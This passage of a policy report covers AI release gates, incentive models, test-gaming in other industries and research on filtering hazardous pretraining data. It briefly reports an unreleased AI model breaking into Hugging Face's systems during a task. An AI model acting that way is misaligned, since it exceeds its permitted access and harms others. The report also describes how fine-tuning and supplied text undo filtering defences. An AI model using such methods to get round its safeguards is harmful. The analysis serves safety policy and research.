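| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follow its own published framework | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| US and UK government testing | Nothing binding | Advise the developer |

A failed evaluation does not automatically block a release under any of these arrangements, though the EU's rules come closest. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million, enough to matter even to a leading developer. But the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so developers have little experience of how it will enforce them.

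The American state laws mostly give legal force to companies' own promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both Californian and EU rules, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable and whether a model has crossed a threshold, using what it calls a holistic judgment. Under SB 53, a company that breaks such a promise risks a penalty, but it may change the promise if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is less than 1% of the cost of the most expensive training runs, so the law probably adds more to b through publicity than through the fine.

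New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

Government testing can still strengthen a company's own gate. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test its Astra model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Outside testers may find hazards that the company missed, and a result that outsiders know about is harder to ignore. But the company invites the testers and decides what to do with their findings.

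The US federal government looks unlikely to impose a national gate soon. In February 2026, Anthropic said that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level, where competitiveness and growth had become the priorities. In November, Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

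### How a weak minimum can reduce safety

A rule can also backfire when everyone obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that adapts its AI for a particular use, such as medical screening. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
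2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer makes its contribution to safety, or abandons the project.
4. The specialist adds to the developer's work, or abandons the project.
5. The finished product earns revenue in proportion to its safety.

In the simplest version, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If T is total safety, g is the developer's contribution and the companies share revenue equally, their profits are

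Developer: T/2 − g²

Specialist: T/2 − (T − g)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and total safety is 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49. The developer can contribute nothing, because it knows that the specialist will have to make up the difference. Doing all the work costs the specialist 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it stays in the market with almost no profit. The developer saves the whole cost of its safety work, and total safety falls to 0.49. The same formulas give the results for other minimums:

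| Minimum required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the developer, 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

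If the companies split revenue equally, a safety minimum for the specialist below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer still does better by contributing. Minimums between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety by up to a quarter. Above 0.5, safety rises to the required level, until the requirement passes 2 and the companies abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, some minimum for the specialist below the unregulated safety level will reduce safety, but none at or above that level will. The harmful range is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

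Minimum safety requirements for both companies can leave everyone better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies would not reach this outcome alone, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. Regulation makes their promises to each other credible. Without it, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised once the developer had done its part.

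Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist again backfired, and rules that fell about equally on both companies could raise profits for both.

The model assumes that penalties are strict enough to guarantee compliance, that each company knows the other's costs, and that customers pay more for a safer product. The assumption about customers matters most for weapons risks. If customers paid nothing for protection against a biological attack, the unregulated developer in this model would provide none, and a weak rule could not make it provide less. Backfiring is more plausible for hazards that worry customers, such as bad medical advice. This kind of backfiring arises when the rule falls on the specialist alone, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the American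 state laws place their duties on the developer.

### When rivals are close

The size of L depends heavily on other companies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster, which would hurt every developer.

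Under this formula, holding back reduces a developer's chance of winning most when the race is close. If two equal rivals each have a 50% chance and one gives up a tenth of its performance, its chance falls to about 47%. A company with nine times its rival's performance would drop only from 90% to 89% by doing the same. If both equal rivals give up a tenth, each still has a 50% chance. A gate therefore hurts a developer's chances much less if it binds every developer than if it binds that developer alone.

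Jensen and colleagues found that giving one developer very cheap computing power can make a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely. If safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves, helping a weaker developer catch up encourages both developers to skimp on safety. They assumed that developers choose their spending at the same time and cannot leave the race, so the model does not cover a company that stops at a gate. It still suggests that a self-imposed gate is least credible when competition is closest.

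Anthropic's new commitments on competitors fit this pattern. They apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better measure at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but might not delay.

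These commitments are easier to believe than an unconditional promise, because they require a delay mainly when it would hurt Anthropic less. They are also harder to plan around, because Anthropic expects that it often won't know which situation it is in, and its staff have to choose training data well before they know how close the competition will be at release.

OpenAI has proposed that the leading developers act together, partly so that careful companies are not put at a commercial disadvantage. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report from around the start of December 2026, OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate protections before crossing each new capability threshold.

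### Whether embarrassment is enough

The people who designed these policies relied partly on companies being embarrassed to miss a public standard. That embarrassment is part of b in the inequality above, so their argument succeeds if b is large enough.

Anthropic could build alone, at a reasonable cost, the safeguards it credits to its old policy. It dropped the unilateral promise for later levels, where the cost could be far higher. Embarrassment seems to have been enough to make Anthropic meet achievable requirements, but it did not make the company keep the more expensive promises.

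Only the risk of public embarrassment now holds Anthropic to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says it will grade its progress publicly and try to avoid lowering a goal just because it can't meet it. By 2 April, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect, it had launched its planned "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. This shows some discipline, though a company can usually launch a project much faster than it can get results. The example goals in Anthropic's announcement cover security, adversarial testing, Claude's behaviour, record-keeping and policy proposals, but none involves leaving hazardous material out of training.

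OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence that a company will accept a real setback without a legal order. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that by 18 August the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was also on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took. РБК-Україна reported that OpenAI later said it had also paused training and testing of its most powerful models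 in September despite losing ground to competitors.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to the gate. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. The breach made the danger to OpenAI itself much more obvious and brought public scrutiny, raising both h and b. OpenAI said the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the breach.

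The pause also did not lead OpenAI to give up the capability. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, and initially offered it only to a small group of vetted customers.

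## How other industries responded to tests they expected

AI developers have had to pass safety evaluations for only about three years, and outsiders rarely see how they choose what to train. Car makers, merging companies and medical device makers have faced tests for much longer, and economists and engineers have studied how they responded. Some companies changed the product, some changed only the test result, and some chose a different project.

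### Counting failures that never happen

The more a test deters companies from submitting dangerous products, the fewer products fail it. If the makers of 60 dangerous products expect a strict test and fix or drop them all beforehand, the failure rate is zero, just as it would be if an easy test let all 60 pass.

Merger authorities have struggled for decades to measure the deterrent effects of their enforcement. *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow* (Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros, 2008) quotes the US Department of Justice telling Congress in 2001 that it believed the deterrent effects of its merger enforcement were very large but had no way to measure them.

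Researchers avoid the problem by making comparisons that don't depend on the failure rate. They can compare products made before and after a new test was announced, or the part of a product that the test covers with a part that it doesn't. When a regulator changes the threshold for a test, researchers can compare the companies that no longer have to take it with those that still do. They can also compare test scores with performance in ordinary use. If scores improve much faster, much of the response was cosmetic.

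### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurance companies fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it began driving them at 40 miles an hour into a rigid barrier that overlapped only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side. Such a crash largely misses the front structure that absorbs most of the energy. Nearly every model already did well in an older test with a 40% overlap, but in the new one only about 10% earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

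A company can still sell a car that rates poorly in IIHS's small overlap crash test, but buyers and IIHS's safety awards put pressure on manufacturers to do well. By the middle of 2016, 13 manufacturers had altered the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

IIHS had tested the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver. Its engineers then ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned good ratings on the driver's side. In the table below, intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

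| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Difference small enough to be chance |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical; the airbags caused the lower rating |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Difference small enough to be chance |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
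| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides when engineers removed the outer panels. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on one side. An inspector who examined the design without crashing the car would have missed that difference.

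The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, so some asymmetry is natural, but they probably don't explain the largest gaps. When IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a model sold worldwide has to pass on both. Only IIHS ran the 25% test, which had previously covered only the driver's side, and the RAV4 did much worse in it on the passenger side.

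The manufacturers had made their cars safer for drivers, and IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But anyone who took the rating as a measure of the whole car's safety would have been badly wrong about the RAV4.

When IIHS published these results in June 2016, it said it might start rating the passenger side the next year. In the first official round, in October 2017, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating and none had a poor or marginal structure (IIHS, 2017). Mueller said that some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention (Jalopnik, *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). Midsize cars are not directly comparable to small SUVs, and some of the new designs may already have been under way. But in April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round also earned a good rating (FenderBender, *IIHS Rates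 Five Small SUVs Good*, 2018). If Mueller is right, companies changed their designs because they expected a test that did not yet exist.

The ratings are also somewhat related to road deaths. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, calculated the death rate for drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Compared with drivers of vehicles rated poor, drivers were 12% less likely to die in vehicles rated good, 11% less likely in those rated acceptable, and 5% less likely in those rated marginal, though the 5% difference could be chance. The study covers all frontal crashes because US crash records don't identify small-overlap ones, so the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger. But vehicles with good ratings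 may have had other safety improvements that the study did not adjust for.

IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It calculated how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles with good ratings had never risen. This method credits the tests with every improvement, including any that manufacturers would have made anyway, so the true number is probably lower.

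### Cars that improved mainly on paper

European carbon dioxide ratings had a worse outcome. In 2008, France and Spain began to tax cars partly according to their official emissions. Germany did the same with its annual car tax in 2009, and the Netherlands followed in 2010. Manufacturers could respond by making cars that burned less fuel, or by getting lower ratings for cars that burned as much as before.

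Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, separated the two by comparing official ratings with fuel use on the road, which they calculated from drivers' fill-ups. Because some people drive harder than others and individual fill-ups are imprecise measures, they split the variation into differences between vehicles, between drivers and between fill-ups.

In a hypothetical example, a car model's emissions rating falls from 160 to 130 grams per kilometre, while its emissions on the road fall from 170 to 160. The rating has improved by 30 grams but road emissions by only 10, so the other 20 grams, two-thirds of the measured improvement, are due to gaming.

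Reynaert and Sallee documented "startling increases" in gaming. In an earlier version of the work, they reported that gaming rose sharply after aggressive policy reforms, which suggests that the reforms encouraged it. They also calculated how much a single company gains by gaming when all its competitors are honest, and found that attaching money to the rating roughly triples that gain.

Surprisingly, car buyers gained on balance from gaming in simulations of the market, even when the ratings fooled them. False ratings lead some people to buy the wrong car, but gaming a test costs less than improving the car, and manufacturers pass on part of the saving through lower prices. The lower prices outweighed the bad choices over a wide range of assumptions. Everyone else lost, because a reduction in emissions that exists only in the rating does nothing for the climate. Customers can't be relied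 on to punish gaming when they benefit from it and other people bear the harm.

### Mergers that companies never proposed

In merger control, an authority can block a deal, clear it, approve it with a promise to monitor the company afterwards, or negotiate a settlement, for instance one in which the companies sell part of the business. Seldeslachts and colleagues studied which of these outcomes discourage other companies from proposing mergers. They expected settlements to deter less than blocks, because companies that settle keep the profits from becoming more efficient, while companies whose merger is blocked gain nothing from it.

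A study of 28 jurisdictions from 1992 to 2005 estimated how the number of mergers that companies notified each year depended on how many the competition authority had recently blocked, settled or monitored. The estimates allowed for the number of notifications in the previous two years, because mergers come in waves, and for economic growth, share prices and changes in the law. When the number of blocked mergers rose by 10%, notifications fell by 1.3% to 1.8% the next year. In the United States, where the average number of blocks rose from 11 to 15 in 2003, this implies about 4.7% fewer notifications in 2004. Settlements and monitoring had no detectable deterrent effect.

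These estimates probably overstate the effect. Seldeslachts and colleagues describe them as an upper bound because of how they handled years without any blocks. In a version of the analysis that uses plain counts, each additional block was followed by at least 43 fewer notifications, but the count doesn't measure how many of those mergers would have harmed anyone. VoxEU reported a different calculation for the Netherlands, which estimated that each enforcement action affected only 7.5 potential mergers. Seldeslachts and colleagues also cite a 1992 study by Eckbo, which found no sign that Canadian mergers were more harmful to competition than American ones when Canada did not enforce its merger law. If Canadian mergers were in fact no more harmful, the American authorities may not have had much harm to deter.

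An AI developer whose model crosses a threshold can usually release it after adding safeguards, which is closer to a merger settlement than to a block. The merger evidence suggests that requiring safeguards before release may do little to discourage companies from starting risky projects, even if the safeguards work.

A 2001 change in American merger law provides a cleaner test. It raised the size at which companies must notify the authorities of a merger in advance from about $10 million to $50 million. The authorities could still challenge smaller mergers under the same legal standard, but first they had to find out about them. In the deterrence formula, P(tested) fell sharply while the consequence of failing did not change.

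*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, it also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to do harm, with other mergers. Among the newly exempt mergers, investigations fell almost to zero and the number of mergers between competitors rose sharply. Nothing similar happened among the larger mergers. *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) estimates the increase at 324 mergers a year.

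The authorities blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it. If the estimate is right, the notification requirement had been preventing about 25 mergers between competitors for every merger of any kind that the authorities blocked, so counting only blocked mergers would have missed nearly all of the system's effect.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the change led to more mergers but not that those mergers did harm. The industry categories in the data are so broad that two companies in the same category may not compete at all. Companies may also have been avoiding paperwork or a mistaken challenge from the authorities. Savings on paperwork don't explain the pattern well, because they applied equally to mergers between companies that don't compete. Fear of a mistaken challenge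 would explain it better, since authorities mostly challenge mergers between competitors.

Later studies found harm in at least some exempt mergers. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann) found that exempt mergers in kidney dialysis led to worse care, as measured by hospitalisation and death rates. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024) studied purchases of publicly listed companies. It found that the merged companies spent less on research and obtained fewer patents when the deal was just below the size threshold for notification than when it was just above it.

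Some companies avoided notifying regulators of a merger by lowering its measured value instead of changing the deal itself. American law forbids this, but Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that deals for privately held companies bunch just below the value at which notification is required. A buyer can keep the official price low by offering the owners something else, such as seats on the board. Prices for customers rose after such deals, according to *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no bunching among deals for listed companies, whose value anyone can look up.

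Other companies made their mergers harder to notice. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* reports that after 2001, the number of mergers with undisclosed terms grew by nearly 50% relative to those with disclosed terms. Merger control thus affected both which projects companies pursued and what they let the authorities see.

### Medical devices after a gate was relaxed

Removing a regulatory requirement can reveal which projects it had been holding back. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence before approval. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. The companies in one survey, most of them young, spent an average of $75 million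 dealing with the FDA for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a lower risk class, often after delays that make the timing hard to predict. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared these device types with similar ones that kept their classification, and checked the results against two other comparison groups.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
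|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Rose by at least 140% | Rose by about 62%, though not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| New companies filing patents | Rose by at least 164% | Rose by 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Fell by 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change, possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations fell by at least 61% |

When the FDA moved a device type from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II, applications rose immediately. Companies probably already had some of these products ready, or were selling them in Europe, and had not thought American approval worth the cost. Patents rose gradually over several years, which suggests that companies also began research they would not otherwise have done. Applications rose by roughly 850% among companies with the least FDA experience, compared with about 50% among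 the most experienced, so the old rules had deterred newcomers most.

These percentages are based on small numbers. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, puts the increase at 2.3 new devices a year for each type, from a base of 0.5. It describes the results on patient harm as somewhat noisy. Only 12 device types moved from Class III to Class II in the main analysis.

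Patients suffered less harm after the FDA relaxed its rules, which Rogers attributes mainly to lawsuits. A company that had complied with the Class II requirements could use that as a defence in court, but it lost this defence when its device moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which have the most to lose in court, while a small company can escape a large claim through bankruptcy. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for another group of devices, whose makers had already lost the defence, safety did not change.

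The benefit also depended on how well doctors and manufacturers understood the device. Rogers estimates that relaxing the rules reduced the share of reported problems that involved serious harm only for device types that had been in use for about 30 years (Class III to Class II) or 63 years (Class II to Class I). The findings show that a demanding approval test can stop companies from proposing useful products, and that passing a test can weaken a company's other reasons to be careful. They don't show that the FDA could safely drop its tests for new and dangerous devices, because it relaxed the rules for devices that it already considered relatively safe.

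### How far the lessons apply to AI

Statistical studies of this kind need many companies or decisions. Wollmann studied more than 57,000 mergers, whereas METR counted only twelve companies with frontier safety policies in 2025. The IIHS comparison is more practical because it needed only seven vehicles. An AI evaluator could test the same model on a hazard the developer expected to be tested on and on a similar one it had no reason to expect. If the model resisted misuse much better on the first, the developer had probably prepared for the test rather than for the danger in general.

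Comparing test results with real use will be harder for AI than for cars. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, so researchers can check whether cars with better ratings protect people. No such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks. The nearest substitute is a determined attack on the model by skilled testers whose methods the developer has not seen. Cyberattacks are much more common, so researchers may learn more from real incidents.

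AI tests also change much faster than crash tests. IIHS kept its 40% overlap test largely unchanged from 1995 until 2022, when it began assessing protection for people in the back seat, so car makers had years to learn what the test required. An AI developer may choose its training data before anyone has written the test that the finished model will face. This makes the test harder to game but also makes it harder to know which precautions will improve the result. The passenger-side test suggests that evaluators could partly solve this by telling developers well in advance which hazards an evaluation will cover, while keeping the exact questions secret.

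Car makers could also fix the problem without giving up much, since a few millimetres of extra material can protect a passenger and leave the rest of the car almost unchanged. AI developers may not have such an easy fix, because dangerous abilities often come with general ability. If a redesign requires large sacrifices, the experience with mergers and medical devices is a better guide than crash tests, and developers are more likely to drop a project or arrange it so that the gate doesn't apply.

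Crash ratings worked without legal force partly because buyers want to survive a crash. Customers put much less pressure on companies when other people bear most of the harm, as with carbon dioxide emissions or a biological attack. Lawsuits may not provide that pressure either, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything that even the largest AI developer owns. The developer could then escape a claim through bankruptcy, as the small device makers could.

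## What filtering training data removes and what it costs

Leaving hazardous text out of the training data is the closest an AI developer can come to an easy redesign. The developer loses less useful material if the hazardous text is easy to separate from it, and removes more of the danger if the knowledge is hard for someone to put back. Researchers have been testing both conditions since 2025, mostly on models far smaller than those leading companies sell.

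### From a score to a filtered model

The method has five steps:

1. A classifier reads each document and gives it a score for how hazardous it appears.
2. The developer chooses a cutoff.
3. The developer removes every document that scores above the cutoff, and usually adds other text so that the model still trains on the same amount.
4. The developer trains a model from scratch on the result.
5. To measure the effect, researchers train a twin on unfiltered data and give both models the same hazardous and harmless questions.

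The choice of cutoff matters because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose one document in a thousand is hazardous, and the classifier flags 95% of hazardous documents and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million documents, it flags 950 hazardous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Over 90% of the discarded text is then harmless, and 50 hazardous documents remain in the training data. A lower cutoff would catch some of those 50 but would also discard more harmless text.

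Real filters flag harmless text as well as hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

### A third of a small margin

Anthropic tried filtering on text about CBRN weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising such text. The one that needed the least compute searched for names on a list of hazardous items. Another, which needed slightly more, learned which pairs of words tend to appear in hazardous documents. A third used a language model specialised in hazardous text and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model at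 the time, to check each document against written rules.

The researchers graded the classifiers with an F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. A perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The researchers used the smaller model because running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much.

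Chen and colleagues also tried using Sonnet as a second check on the small model's choices. Surprisingly, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. They had graded the classifiers on AI-written test documents, and they suspect that real training documents are too different for those grades to apply. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's score to predict what a filter will do and has to train models to find out, which takes much longer.

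The main result came from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, but the filtered model got only 29 fewer questions right per 1,000. Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to almost half of the margin.

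The unfiltered model already did badly on these questions, so the result is weak evidence about a model that knows enough to be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark's biology questions, higher than either of Anthropic's models scored on its own set. A three-point difference on such a test is hard to translate into a difference in danger.

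Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code or prose at the filtering cutoff they chose. The mathematics results were noisy, and some cutoffs seemed to help while others seemed to hurt. When they filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in chemistry and biology. They picked the cutoff after comparing several, so a developer that had to choose in advance might get a worse trade-off.

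### How cheaply an attacker can undo it

O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect by removing much more. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on questions that were harder to answer by guessing. In one version, the model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

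The filtered models also continued to lack hazardous knowledge after the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business might when adapting a model to its own needs. By contrast, circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal processing of hazardous material, quickly lost its effect.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that many steps take little computation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filter's effect for less than $100.

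The text may be the harder part to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and that the documents were chosen to be fairly harmless. Someone who wanted dangerous material would need expertise to find and check it. But nobody knows how good the material has to be for the attack to succeed.

In some fields, the data that developers filter out is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, on data without viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but performed about the same on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the viral sequences, most of which are public. This restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, even for the largest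 model, which had three billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

There is also some doubt about why filtered models resist fine-tuning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite some of the parameters of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing its outputs. The rewritten model improved more slowly under fine-tuning attack than the filtered one. Filtered models may therefore recover slowly partly because of the form of their parameters, and not only because of the knowledge they lack.

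An evaluator that first spent $100 fine-tuning the model on good data could erase much of the advantage the developer hoped to gain by filtering its training data.

### When the missing text is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the prompt includes that fact. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, but in the open-book version it also saw the abstract containing the answer, as an AI agent might after searching the web. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

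Circuit breaking worked better here. Models trained with it often failed to answer even when given the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text got past every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including the combination.

This limit matters less when the hazardous information is easy to find, because a person who can look it up gains little from a model that repeats it. It matters more if the model can combine scattered documents, explain them to a novice or correct the novice's mistakes. The open-book test measured none of these abilities, since each answer was in a single short passage.

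A company that keeps its model's weights private could benefit from the limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could filter the training data, then connect the model to a specialised database only for trusted users. Vaccine researchers would get the help they need, and other users could extract less from the model. An open-weight developer cannot restrict access this way, because anyone can connect its model to any source.

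### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in documents that otherwise look harmless. Models can learn a lot from short fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) classified individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a useful related subject. In one version of the filter, the model could use a flagged token as context but did not learn to predict it. In the other, they also replaced the token with a blank marker, so the model couldn't use it as context either.

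For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. It also reduced medical ability much further. Rathi and Radford measure this as a slowdown, the number of times more computation a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They were slightly worse at biology, but no worse at other sciences or the humanities.

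Replacing tokens also made the knowledge harder to restore. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text as for a model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method. With document filtering, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had a far larger advantage over the post-training methods they tested, but the two studies used different models, subjects and measures, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

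The slowdown grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same trend in models of up to five billion parameters. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more that is specific to a subject, so they lose more when a developer removes text about it.

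However, these comparisons are with an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that bigger filtered models are still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000-fold, a developer that used 7,000 times as much computation would have a filtered model as good at medical text as the original unfiltered one. The slowdown might keep growing and delay that point, but a capability threshold is a fixed level of ability, so a filter that keeps one generation of models below it may not keep the next generation below it.

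Label errors also weaken filtering. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped a small share of the classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective. A stricter cutoff can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more of the data the developer wanted to keep.

Glarou and Jaggi cite Rathi and Radford's finding that the filter works less well if the developer starts using it later in pretraining. A company that learns halfway through a run that it must pass a new safety evaluation would therefore benefit less from filtering the remaining data than if it had filtered from the start.

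### Knowledge in a removable part of the model

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a company that wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories but not to the public has to train two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. Researchers working with Anthropic have tried to confine dual-use knowledge to a part of the model that a developer can delete.

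Shilov and colleagues set aside a small share of a model's parameters for biology and trained the model on Wikipedia. On articles labelled as biology, training could change only the reserved parameters. On text known to be harmless, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. On unlabelled text, training proceeded as normal. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

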